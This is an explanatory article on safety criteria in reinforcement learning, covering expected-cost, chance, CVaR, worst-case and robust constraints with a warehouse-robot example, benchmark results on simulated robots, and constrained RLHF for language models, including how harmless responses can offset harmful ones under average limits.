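# Expected-cost and worst-case safety criteria in reinforcement learning, and the data each one requires

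## What do the different safety criteria promise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, observes what follows and receives a numerical reward that scores the result. Over many attempts, it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers use the method to train robots, control data-centre cooling and fine-tune large language models.

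Reward alone is a poor measure of harm. A robot can earn an excellent score after crashing many times in training, or by taking a shortcut that occasionally ends in a crash. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds explicit safety requirements to the pursuit of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports keeping these requirements separate from reward because a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may be impossible to represent properly with a smooth numerical penalty.

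"Safe" can mean that a system does little harm on average, that it seldom does serious harm, or that it never does. Data can be enough to establish that average harm is low without being enough to establish that serious harm never happens. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) listed how much training data is needed to find a safe policy as one of five basic questions in the field, and noted that few studies had addressed it. The answer depends on which kind of safety the policy must provide.

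### The model behind the definitions

Nearly all work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, which describes whatever matters for the future. For a robot, the state includes its position and speed, and perhaps the positions of nearby vehicles. The agent picks an action a using a rule called its policy, π. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward. A complete run is called an episode and lasts at most H steps, where H is the horizon. Two episodes under the same policy can turn out differently because the starting state, the transitions and sometimes the policy involve chance.

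The designers usually do not know the transition probabilities, so they cannot simply calculate how safe a policy is. They have to estimate the probabilities, or their consequences, from a finite number of observed runs.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, gives each step a cost c ≥ 0 for undesirable behaviour, in addition to a reward. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a simple version. The costs of an episode add up to a total C, and the designer sets a budget d. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost, E[C], is at most d. An expected value is the average over an unlimited number of episodes. In the paper's simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25.

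Many formulations also discount costs by multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts about 37 percent as much as the same collision at the start. Below, C is the undiscounted total unless a formula shows γ.

The running example is a warehouse robot. One episode is one delivery from a shelf to the packing station, and the robot can take either of two routes.

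- **The aisle** is narrow. The robot scrapes the racking twice or four times per delivery, with equal chance, and each scrape costs 1.
- **The crossing** is wider and faster, so it earns more reward, but forklift trucks use it as well. In 999 deliveries out of 1,000 the robot touches nothing. In the remaining one it hits a forklift, at a cost of 1,000.

The budget is d = 5 per delivery.

### From average harm to no harm at all

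The expected-cost criterion is the limit already built into the CMDP:

E[C] ≤ d.

The aisle costs 3 on average, and the crossing costs 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Both are within the budget, and a reward-maximizing agent takes the crossing. If the warehouse lowers the budget to 2, the aisle fails and the only route left is the crossing, which carries the risk of a serious collision. Under an expected-cost criterion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision costing 1,000 counts the same as one certain scrape costing 1. Anyone who disagrees needs either different costs or a different criterion.

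The expected-cost criterion is popular partly because it is convenient. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into one weighted sum and maximise it with standard methods.

The high-probability criterion, also known as a chance constraint, limits how often something forbidden happens:

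P(violation) ≤ δ.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, so the designer has to define what counts as one. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) defines a violation as a total discounted cost C above the budget d, so its requirement is P(C ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the system to stay inside a set of safe states at every step of the episode with probability at least 1 − δ, and notes that this is not equivalent to limiting the expected cost.

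If a violation is a total cost above 5, the aisle never has one. The crossing has one with probability 0.001, which passes if δ is 0.01 and fails if δ is 0.0001. The size of the harm doesn't affect the result, so the crossing would pass at δ = 0.01 even if a collision had a cost of a million. But the result can depend entirely on which event counts as a violation. The aisle exceeds a budget of 2 in half of all deliveries, yet it has no violations if the forbidden event is hitting a vehicle.

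A chance constraint on the total is also harder to handle than a limit on the average. Lu and Yi attribute the difficulty to the constraint's dependence on the whole episode. Whether one more scrape exceeds the budget depends on how many came before, so the policy may need to track its remaining budget.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, brings the size of the harm back in. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and the requirement is

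CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, where CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[max(C − u, 0)] / α }.

The best u in this formula is a threshold that separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess of those episodes above the threshold. In an example from Tetteh and Fleming, a policy incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, below their budget of 25, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

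In the warehouse example, CVaR at α = 0.01 is the average cost of the worst 1 percent of deliveries. On the aisle, each of these deliveries costs 4. On the crossing, one in ten of them is a collision, which raises the average to 100, so the route fails. The result depends on α. At α = 0.2, the average includes many more harmless deliveries, so it drops to exactly 5 and the crossing passes. Because CVaR is an average, a policy can satisfy it even when single episodes go over budget.

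The literature has two opposite conventions for α. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) defines CVaR at level α as the average over the worst 1 − α of episodes, so α = 0.99 refers to the worst 1 percent.

The worst-case criterion rules violations out altogether. Let τ be the first-violation time, the step at which the first violation occurs, with τ = ∞ if none ever does. The requirement is

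P(τ = ∞) = 1.

Many authors call this almost-sure safety. *Assured RL* (2020) defines it using a marked state that the process enters when damage first occurs. A policy is safe if the probability of ever reaching that state is zero. The crossing fails this test because a collision is possible, and it would still fail if the chance were one in a billion. The aisle passes because it can produce at most four scrapes.

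*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) uses a toy problem to show how a strict limit on damage differs from a limit on its average. Going left adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right stops both from accumulating. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage 5. If the limit of 5 applies only to expected damage, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Damage still averages 5, but it varies widely and reaches 6 or more in about a third of episodes (a probability of (5/6)^6).

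All these definitions take the transition probabilities as given, whatever they are. A robust criterion allows for not knowing them. The designer states a set 𝒫 of models, and the limit has to hold in every one:

max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[C] ≤ d.

The robust form of the expected-cost limit requires the average cost to stay within the limit under every model in a set. The other criteria can be made robust in the same way. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, describes the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. "Worst case" here means the worst model in the set, and the requirement within each model may still be an average over runs. Suppose the warehouse has few records, and they are consistent with any collision rate up to one in 100. The crossing could then cost as much as 10 per delivery on average, so it fails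 the limit of 5. The aisle passes if its average cost is at most 5 under every model in the set. The criterion gives no guarantee for collision rates outside the set.

| Criterion | Requirement, with d = 5 | Aisle | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | average cost at most 5 | passes (3) | passes (1) |
| High probability, δ = 0.01 | cost above 5 in at most 1 delivery in 100 | passes (never) | passes (1 in 1,000) |
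| High probability, δ = 0.0001 | cost above 5 in at most 1 delivery in 10,000 | passes (never) | fails (1 in 1,000) |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | average of the worst 1 percent at most 5 | passes (4) | fails (100) |
| Worst case | cost never above 5 | passes (at most 4) | fails |
| Robust expected cost | average at most 5 for any collision rate up to 1 in 100 | passes (3, if the scrapes are the same in every model) | fails (up to 10) |

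### The chance of a bad run and the chance of bad data

In "With 99 percent probability, the robot completes its delivery without a collision," the probability refers to the robot's next run, but in "With 99 percent probability, the policy is safe," it usually refers to the data that someone used to choose or test the policy.

The permitted violation probability δ belongs to the first kind of statement. It applies to runs of the policy after the designers have chosen it. The second kind needs a separate symbol, β, for the probability that the data were unrepresentative by chance and led to a wrong conclusion. The confidence is 1 − β. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), a study of electricity planning, likewise describes β as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of samples.

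A complete high-probability guarantee limits both the chance that a run exceeds its budget and the chance that the data were misleading. Lu and Yi prove that, with probability at least 1 − β over the data, their algorithm returns a policy that exceeds its budget in at most a fraction δ of runs. Suppose a company has such a guarantee for a policy that uses the crossing, with δ = 0.001 and β = 0.05. The policy has a true collision rate p, which testing does not change. If the data were representative, p is at most 0.001, and the robot takes that risk on every delivery. If the data were misleading, p is higher, and the guarantee does not limit how much higher. The company takes the risk of misleading data only once, when it adopts the policy, but if it then installs the policy on 500 robots, all 500 share the error.

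A safety guarantee is easiest to misread when it holds with high confidence over the data but bounds only the average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that learns a model of the environment while it acts. It draws many candidate models and accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays below a slightly tightened budget in every one of them. They prove that, with high probability, every policy run during training and the final policy are safe, meaning that E[C] ≤ d. They state in the appendix that this is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", and that the high probability refers to the randomness of learning and of drawing the candidate models, which makes it a β. A policy that always takes the crossing meets their definition of safety, with an average cost of 1 against a budget of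 5, even though it hits a forklift once in 1,000 deliveries.

Work on language models has the same structure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, then optimise helpfulness under a limit on average harmfulness. They hold back part of the data for a final test. If an upper confidence bound on the average harm exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Their δ corresponds to β and is the probability that the procedure returns an unsafe model. "Unsafe" means too harmful on average over the prompts, so a model that is safe by this definition can still give a very harmful answer to a rare prompt.

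Misreading a safety guarantee would be especially serious in medicine. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes an algorithm for adjusting insulin doses, with one parameter set to 0.05. This is the accepted chance that the algorithm switches to a way of dosing that makes low blood sugar more common, not the patient's chance of having low blood sugar.

### Safe from when, and for how long

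The criteria leave two further choices open. One is whether every policy the agent tries during training has to be safe, or only the finished one. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues sort existing algorithms by this choice. Some aim for the required safety once learning has converged and only encourage it before then, while others guarantee it during training as well. The survey lists several of the best-known methods for expected-cost limits, including constrained policy optimisation, as having no theoretical guarantee of safety either during training or after convergence.

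In the warehouse, a robot that learns how dangerous the crossing is by driving across it may hit a forklift and hurt its driver during training, even if its final policy is flawless. Offline learning avoids this problem because the agent learns from recorded data without running a policy of its own. Training in a simulator also avoids it because simulated crashes hurt nobody.

When safety is required throughout training, every policy used during that time must be safe. Mestres and colleagues bound how far the policies can exceed the safety limit across K successive updates. The excess allowed depends on estimation error, and a stricter limit with a matching margin can absorb it. The maximum probability that the guarantee fails grows in proportion to K, so a failure probability of 0.00001 per update gives at most 0.01 over a thousand updates. Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid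 robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory. Vignola and colleagues also cover the whole of training, but they limit each policy's average cost, so their guarantee still allows a collision during training.

The other choice is the period over which the limit applies. Wachi and colleagues distinguish seven common formulations, which differ largely in this choice. Two limit an expected total over the episode, either of costs or of visits to unsafe states. One is the high-probability criterion, which limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Another limits the expected cost at each step. The remaining three require compliance with probability one, either with a limit on the total cost, a constant limit on the cost of each step, or a limit on the cost of each step that changes over time.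 According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability-one versions usually give more safety and less reward.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) counts any cost above the limit at each step, and an agent can't offset that excess with lower costs at other steps. If the warehouse sets a limit of 1 per step, each scrape is acceptable but the collision is not. A limit of 0 rules out the aisle too. According to the survey's analysis, capping an episode's total cost with probability one amounts to capping each step's cost at the remaining budget. For example, a robot with a budget of 5 that has already scraped four times may incur a cost of at most 1 on its next step.

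Small risks add up over repeated deliveries. *EigenSafe* (2025) treats the first exit from the safe set as a permanent failure, so the probability of still being safe can never rise over time. If the robot makes 200 deliveries a day over the crossing, it completes 1,000 in five days. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of at least one collision in that time is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. To keep the five-day risk to 1 percent, the collision rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per delivery. Only the worst-case criterion needs no such adjustment, because a collision probability of zero per delivery remains zero over any number of deliveries.

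The aisle can also fail if the criterion covers a longer period. Over 1,000 deliveries, scrapes in the aisle cost about 3,000 in total, while the crossing has an expected cost of 1,000. If the warehouse limits the expected cost of wear and damage over that period to 2,000, only the aisle exceeds the limit.

### Symbols

Authors use the same letters for different things. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026), for example, ε is the permitted violation probability, while in Lu and Yi's theorem it is the amount of reward the learned policy may lose. From here on, each symbol has one meaning. The two easiest to confuse are p, which is a property of a policy and usually unknown, and δ, which is a limit that somebody chose.

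| Symbol | Meaning | Other usage |
|---|---|---|
| d | budget: the limit on the total cost of an episode | ξ in Wachi and colleagues; in Mestres and colleagues d is the number of policy parameters |
| δ | permitted probability that an episode contains a violation | a failure probability over data in Vignola and colleagues and Chittepu and colleagues |
| α | the worst fraction of episodes, over which CVaR averages | some authors average over the worst 1 − α |
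| β | probability, over the data, that a conclusion drawn from them is wrong; confidence is 1 − β | ζ in Lu and Yi |
| ε | accuracy: the permitted error in an estimate, or the permitted shortfall of a learned policy from the best one | permitted violation probability in the scenario approach |
| p | a policy's true probability of a violation per episode | often has no symbol of its own |
| n | number of independent observations, usually episodes | the running number of the training episode in Vignola and colleagues |
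| H | horizon: the largest number of steps in an episode | T in Mestres and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues |
| γ | discount factor | Wachi and colleagues use separate factors for reward and cost |

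## Does a limit on average cost protect against the worst episodes?

It gives some protection, because in the standard model costs are never negative, but far less than the size of the budget suggests. Markov's inequality states how much. For any total cost C ≥ 0 and any threshold d′ > 0,

P(C > d′) ≤ E[C] / d′.

Episodes that cost more than d′ add at least d′ × P(C > d′) to the average, and the others add at least zero, so P(C > d′) is at most the average divided by d′. If the mean is 25, at most one episode in ten costs more than 250. For episodes that cost more than 25, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. To get the chance of exceeding 25 below 1 percent with this bound, the designer has to hold the mean at 0.25, a hundredth of the original budget.

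Nobody can tighten Markov's inequality without knowing more about the policy. If 99 episodes in 100 cost nothing and the remaining one costs slightly more than 25, the mean is just over 0.25 and the bound is almost exact. For other policies, such as the warehouse crossing, the bound is very loose. The crossing has a mean cost of 1, so the inequality caps the chance of a delivery costing more than 5 at 20 percent, but the true figure is 0.1 percent. An operator who relied on the inequality to guarantee 0.1 percent would require a mean of at most 0.005 and reject this route, even though it already meets the target.

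By the same reasoning, the worst fraction α of episodes can't contribute more than the whole mean, so their average cost, CVaR_α, is at most E[C]/α. With a mean of 25, the worst tenth of episodes can average as much as 250, but only if the other nine tenths have zero cost.

A CVaR limit, CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, is stronger because it bounds both the violation probability and the mean. The violation probability is at most α, because if more than a fraction α of episodes cost more than d, the worst fraction α would all cost more than d, and so their average would too. The mean is at most d, because the worst episodes cost at least as much on average as all episodes do. A limit on the violation probability bounds neither the mean nor the CVaR unless the designer also knows a ceiling, C_max, on the cost of one episode.

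| If the policy satisfies | mean cost is at most | P(C > d) is at most | average of the worst fraction α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[C] ≤ m | m | m/d | m/α |
| CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | d | α | d |
| P(C > d) ≤ δ, with δ ≤ α and C ≤ C_max | d + δC_max | δ | d + (δ/α)C_max |
| C ≤ d in every episode | d | 0 | d |

### When the average is the probability

In one important case the expected-cost and high-probability criteria are the same thing. Suppose a violation costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and the episode ends at the first violation. The total cost is then 1 if a violation occurs and 0 if none does, so

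E[C] = 1 × P(τ ≤ H) + 0 × P(τ > H) = P(τ ≤ H).

The requirement E[C] ≤ δ is now the chance constraint, so any algorithm for expected-cost limits can be used on it. When δ = 0, it becomes the worst-case criterion, because a nonnegative cost can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

The robot can keep running after a violation if the designer adds a flag to the state that records whether one has happened, and counts only the first violation in the cost. If "violation" means exceeding a cost budget d, the state must also include the running total, so that the violation is counted on the step where the total passes d.

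The identity no longer holds when later violations also count. A robot that enters a forbidden zone once and stays there for 50 steps then has a cost of 50, although only one episode went wrong. In this setting, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, require the system to stay in its safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They replace this requirement with a lower bound on the expected fraction of the episode's H steps that the system spends in the safe set, and show that a bound of 1 − δ/H is enough. That bound allows at most δ unsafe steps per episode on average, and the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them.

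With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, or one step in 100,000. A similar-sounding requirement, that a fraction 1 − δ of steps be safe, would allow ten unsafe steps per episode on average, so a policy could satisfy it and still commit a violation in every episode. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) describes this time-averaged condition as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and adds slack to the constraint to make it sufficient over a chosen horizon.

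The stricter limit has a price. Take a policy that goes wrong in one episode out of 200 but spends 50 steps in the unsafe zone when it does. Its violation probability is 0.005, half of what δ = 0.01 permits. Its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.25, which is 25 times the limit. Chen and colleagues bound the reward that a designer can lose by excluding such policies. If V_prob is the best reward under the chance constraint and V_avg the best under the strict average limit, then

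V_avg ≤ V_prob ≤ V_avg + λδ(H − 1)/H.

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the average constraint, the rate at which the attainable reward rises as the constraint loosens. When safety is easy to achieve, λ is small and the substitute loses little reward. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent any behaviour. As δ falls, the bound shrinks more slowly than it appears to, because λ depends on δ.

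Discounting also breaks the identity, because a violation late in the episode then counts for less than 1. Mestres and colleagues calculate that the violation probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δH(1 − γ). This excess is small compared with δ only when 1 − γ is small compared with 1/H. Tightening the constant in the constraint removes the excess but requires more caution.

A conservative limit on expected cost can therefore substitute for a chance constraint, and *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on that fact. The paper also proves that an optimal policy under a chance constraint may only need to toss a weighted coin between two actions in each state. In the warehouse, if the permitted collision rate were 0.0005, the robot could use the crossing for half its deliveries and the aisle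 for the rest. A chance constraint, like a limit on average cost, lets safe deliveries offset dangerous ones, which the worst-case criterion does not allow.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A robot that has used up its cost budget should behave differently from one that has just started. Policies trained under an average limit usually can't, because their state does not include the cost already incurred. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds a state variable z that starts at the budget d and falls by the cost of each step. The agent receives the ordinary task reward while z is at least zero, and a penalty instead at every step where z is negative.

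An infinite penalty for exceeding the budget turns an ordinary average into a worst-case guarantee. Any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite expected score exceeds the budget with probability zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that if such a policy is optimal for the modified problem, it is also optimal among all policies that satisfy the budget almost surely.

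Training in practice requires a finite penalty for exceeding the cost limit, so the best policy may still accept a small chance of exceeding it. In tests on a simulated double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with outlying costs, but raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased the number again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this increase to numerical problems, since the ordinary task costs were between zero and one.

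The double pendulum also shows that an average limit can fail even when the physics has no randomness. Two methods that limit expected cost produced policies that favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The mean cost stayed within the budget, but costs varied widely between episodes, and in a few the agent behaved much like one trained with no safety limit. On a simpler pendulum task, every evaluated episode of the versions with a budget variable stayed within the limit of 30. Sootla and colleagues call these policies safe with probability one, but their evidence is five training runs with 100 episodes each, which doesn't prove that claim. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, some episodes still exceeded the limit. Their method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

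### Tails measured in simulated robots

The inequalities bound how bad the worst episodes can be. To find out how bad they are in trained policies, Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard algorithms in October 2026 on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot problems. All five are designed to limit expected cost. Three are Lagrangian methods, which subtract λ times the cost from the reward and raise λ while the estimated mean cost is above the limit. Two policies with the same mean cost lead to the same adjustment of λ, even if their worst episodes are very different.

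The cost limit was 25 in each task. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes with new layouts and averaged its ten highest episode costs. They had results from all five algorithms only for PointGoal1.

| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
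| FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation) | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

Across the three tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The figure of 455 comes from a single training run.

The algorithms were designed to keep average cost within the budget, but in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they failed, with averages from 47 to 87. Only CPO on PointGoal1 combined a satisfactory average with very costly episodes. Its mean cost of 19 was within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of all the cost. It also barely did the task, earning about a ninth of the reward that the best algorithms did.

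In a more extreme case from a later experiment in the same paper, an algorithm named OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 on a task called PointPush1, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204. That tenth accounts for essentially all of the mean, so the other nine tenths must have cost almost nothing. Someone who watched only a few typical runs would have thought the policy harmless.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the tail under control with four families of stronger constraints:

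- a model of which states are still recoverable, with the agent pursuing reward only in those states
- the remaining budget as part of the state, following Sauté RL
- a Lagrangian method that adjusts λ according to the worst recent episodes instead of the mean
- a model that predicts the whole distribution of future cost from each state and action, and penalises the upper end of it

All four penalty families failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, reward on PointGoal1 fell towards zero, while cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. The third and fourth families did no better on PointButton1, where cost in the worst tenth stayed between 200 and 420. The archive holds 38 training runs, each with a different configuration and one random seed, so a poor result could reflect either a poor method or an unlucky run. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards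 may lie in the places the robot has to pass through, in which case a selective penalty could do little to help.

Different budgets may explain why the budget variable failed for Tetteh and Fleming but left only a few costly episodes when Sootla and colleagues used it in Safety Gym. Sootla and colleagues set the budget at the average cost of an agent with no safety limit. Tetteh and Fleming were asking for a much larger reduction, since the settings that kept a high reward on PointGoal1 had mean costs far above 25. They also tried only four settings.

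Results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to move without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of an earlier method, penalises the predicted tail of the cost and explores optimistically. It kept the worst tenth within budget in every run on three of the tasks, and in four runs out of five on the fourth, Walker2d. In the remaining Walker2d run, the worst tenth had a cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 308 and a worst-tenth cost of 597.

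Versions of OQ-SAC that penalised the mean cost instead of the tail were also safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them. SAC-Lagrangian produced a policy with a safe tail on HalfCheetah when they lowered its internal target for the mean from 25 to 10, and on Hopper when they set the target to 5. Those two results come from one run each, and the HalfCheetah policy earned only about 60 percent of OQ-SAC's reward. Still, they show that a strict enough limit on average cost can keep the tail safe on some tasks. Both targets were looser than the mean of 2.5 that Markov's inequality would require to guarantee that the worst tenth of episodes stays within 25.

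Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a tail is controllable when a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Every evaluated OQ-SAC episode on HalfCheetah stayed within budget, as did 99.5 percent on Walker2d, and reward was high on both. On PointButton1 only 7 percent stayed within budget, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes had almost no reward. The explanation fits all eight tasks, but all the successes were locomotion tasks and all the failures were navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds could be responsible.

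They tried to separate the two by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1, again with one run per setting. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard, 116 with two, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. These averages were over budget in every setting, and the result for two hazards breaks the upward pattern. With two hazards, 94 percent of episodes stayed within budget. Judged on those 100 episodes, the policy would pass a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 but exceed a CVaR limit with α = 0.1 by a factor of almost five.

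### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

In language models, an average limit can be weaker still. Developers commonly fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a cost model that learns from separate judgments of harm. In the formulation that Chittepu and colleagues give, training maximises average reward subject to

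E[c(x, y)] ≤ 0,

where x is a prompt, y is the response and c is the score from the cost model. One prompt and its response make up an episode.

Unlike a robot's costs, these scores can be negative. A positive score means a response is harmful, and a negative score means it is harmless. Markov's inequality requires nonnegative costs, so it does not apply. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts whose responses score −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies the constraint even though half of its responses are harmful. They call this "safety compensation".

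The problem can be larger than in the example. If scores range from −10 to +5, two thirds of responses could score +5 and the average would still be zero. If scores have no lower limit, any share of harmful responses below 100% can satisfy the constraint. The constraint also rewards excessive caution, because an overly guarded reply to one prompt can offset a harmful reply to another.

Peng and colleagues prevent harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones. Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces the score c with max(c, 0), so every harmless response counts as zero. The average of max(c, 0) is zero only if harmful responses have probability zero, so limiting this average to zero restores the worst-case criterion. During training, RePO uses the cost model to divide each batch into harmless and harmful responses. It improves only helpfulness on the harmless responses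 and weighs helpfulness against harm on the harmful ones. The weight on harm can only increase, up to a ceiling.

Peng and colleagues compared the method with Safe RLHF on two small models. They scored the results with the same kind of cost model that guided the training, so they also had GPT-4 judge safety, mostly on other prompts.

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Harmless, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
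|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF comfortably met its constraint on Llama3.2-3B, but nearly one in four responses was still harmful. RePO produced fewer harmful responses, but its mean cost was also much lower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the credit. Alpaca-7B is a fairer test because the two mean costs are close, and there RePO cut the share of harmful responses from 9.4 to 3.9 percent. Neither model came near the guarantee that the theory describes for a perfect solution, and GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of RePO's responses unsafe.

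More certainty about the average cost doesn't protect against the worst responses. In the high-confidence version of Safe RLHF that Chittepu and colleagues published in 2025, the final test adds a margin of t × s/√m to the average cost of m held-out responses, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution at the chosen confidence. The guarantee assumes that the sample average is normally distributed and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. If a model's responses alternate between costs of −10 and +5, a larger sample shrinks the margin and makes it more certain that the average is −2.5, but half the responses are still harmful.

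The experimental results are consistent with the test's guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues accepted a 0.1 chance of returning a model whose average cost was too high. In 30 trials with 1,000 training examples, they found no such model. They also ran Safe RLHF and the high-confidence version once at each of five cost limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence version met all five. The cost model classified between 97 and 99 percent of the high-confidence models' responses as harmless. A low enough average cost can therefore coincide with few harmful responses in practice, although the theorem does not guarantee this.

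### Constraining the whole distribution

Later work tries to limit the highest costs directly. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's full distribution of costs with the distribution before safety training. Ideally, the cost would be lower at every quantile, so that the worst 1 percent of responses, for example, would be less harmful than the worst 1 percent before training. Designers can give more weight to the upper quantiles, and one choice of weights yields CVaR.

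Chittepu and colleagues' algorithm enforces a weaker constraint than the ideal. It requires the improvements at the quantiles where the new model is better to add up to a large total, but this alone still allows the new model to be worse at other quantiles. They report that these reversals typically become small by the end of training.

The experiments covered seven variants of a three-billion-parameter model, with three runs each. The cost model classified 97 percent of responses as harmless with CVaR weights, against 93 percent for Safe RLHF. Two of the seven variants scored below Safe RLHF, at 92 percent with uniform weights and 88 percent with a focus on a single quantile. The CVaR variant had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, as its designers intended. The reward model scored its responses as less helpful. The advantage almost disappeared on HarmBench,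 a separate set of adversarial prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR variant in 29 percent of comparisons and Safe RLHF in 25 percent, with ties in the rest, and this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

A related approach applies CVaR to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that optimises the average reward of the worst fraction α of the responses a model might give to a prompt. A good response therefore cannot make up for a bad one to the same prompt. But the method does not require this average to meet any threshold, so it sets no limit on harm.

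None of these criteria can correct a cost model that scores responses wrongly. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the scores from Safe RLHF's cost model depend more on alarming words than on meaning. For example, the model rated a reply as unsafe when it only told a novelist to call a locksmith. They also show that training on comparisons can give a harmless response a cost above zero because the alternatives were even more harmless, and that this can happen with only five responses.

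### The case for limiting the average

Despite these weaknesses, the expected-cost criterion has real advantages. The main one is that expected cost is linear, so a policy that follows one rule half the time and another rule the other half has the average of their two costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to steer a finished language model without retraining it. Because the constraint is linear and the objective is concave, the search over all possible policies reduces to a search for one number, the weight λ in the score r − λc. The expected cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the right value.

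The reduction needs at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. No policy can meet this condition when costs are rectified and the limit is zero, because the average of max(c, 0) can't be negative. Peng and colleagues say that the usual theory is therefore likely to fail under strict constraints, which is why RePO uses a penalty that only increases instead of searching for a balance.

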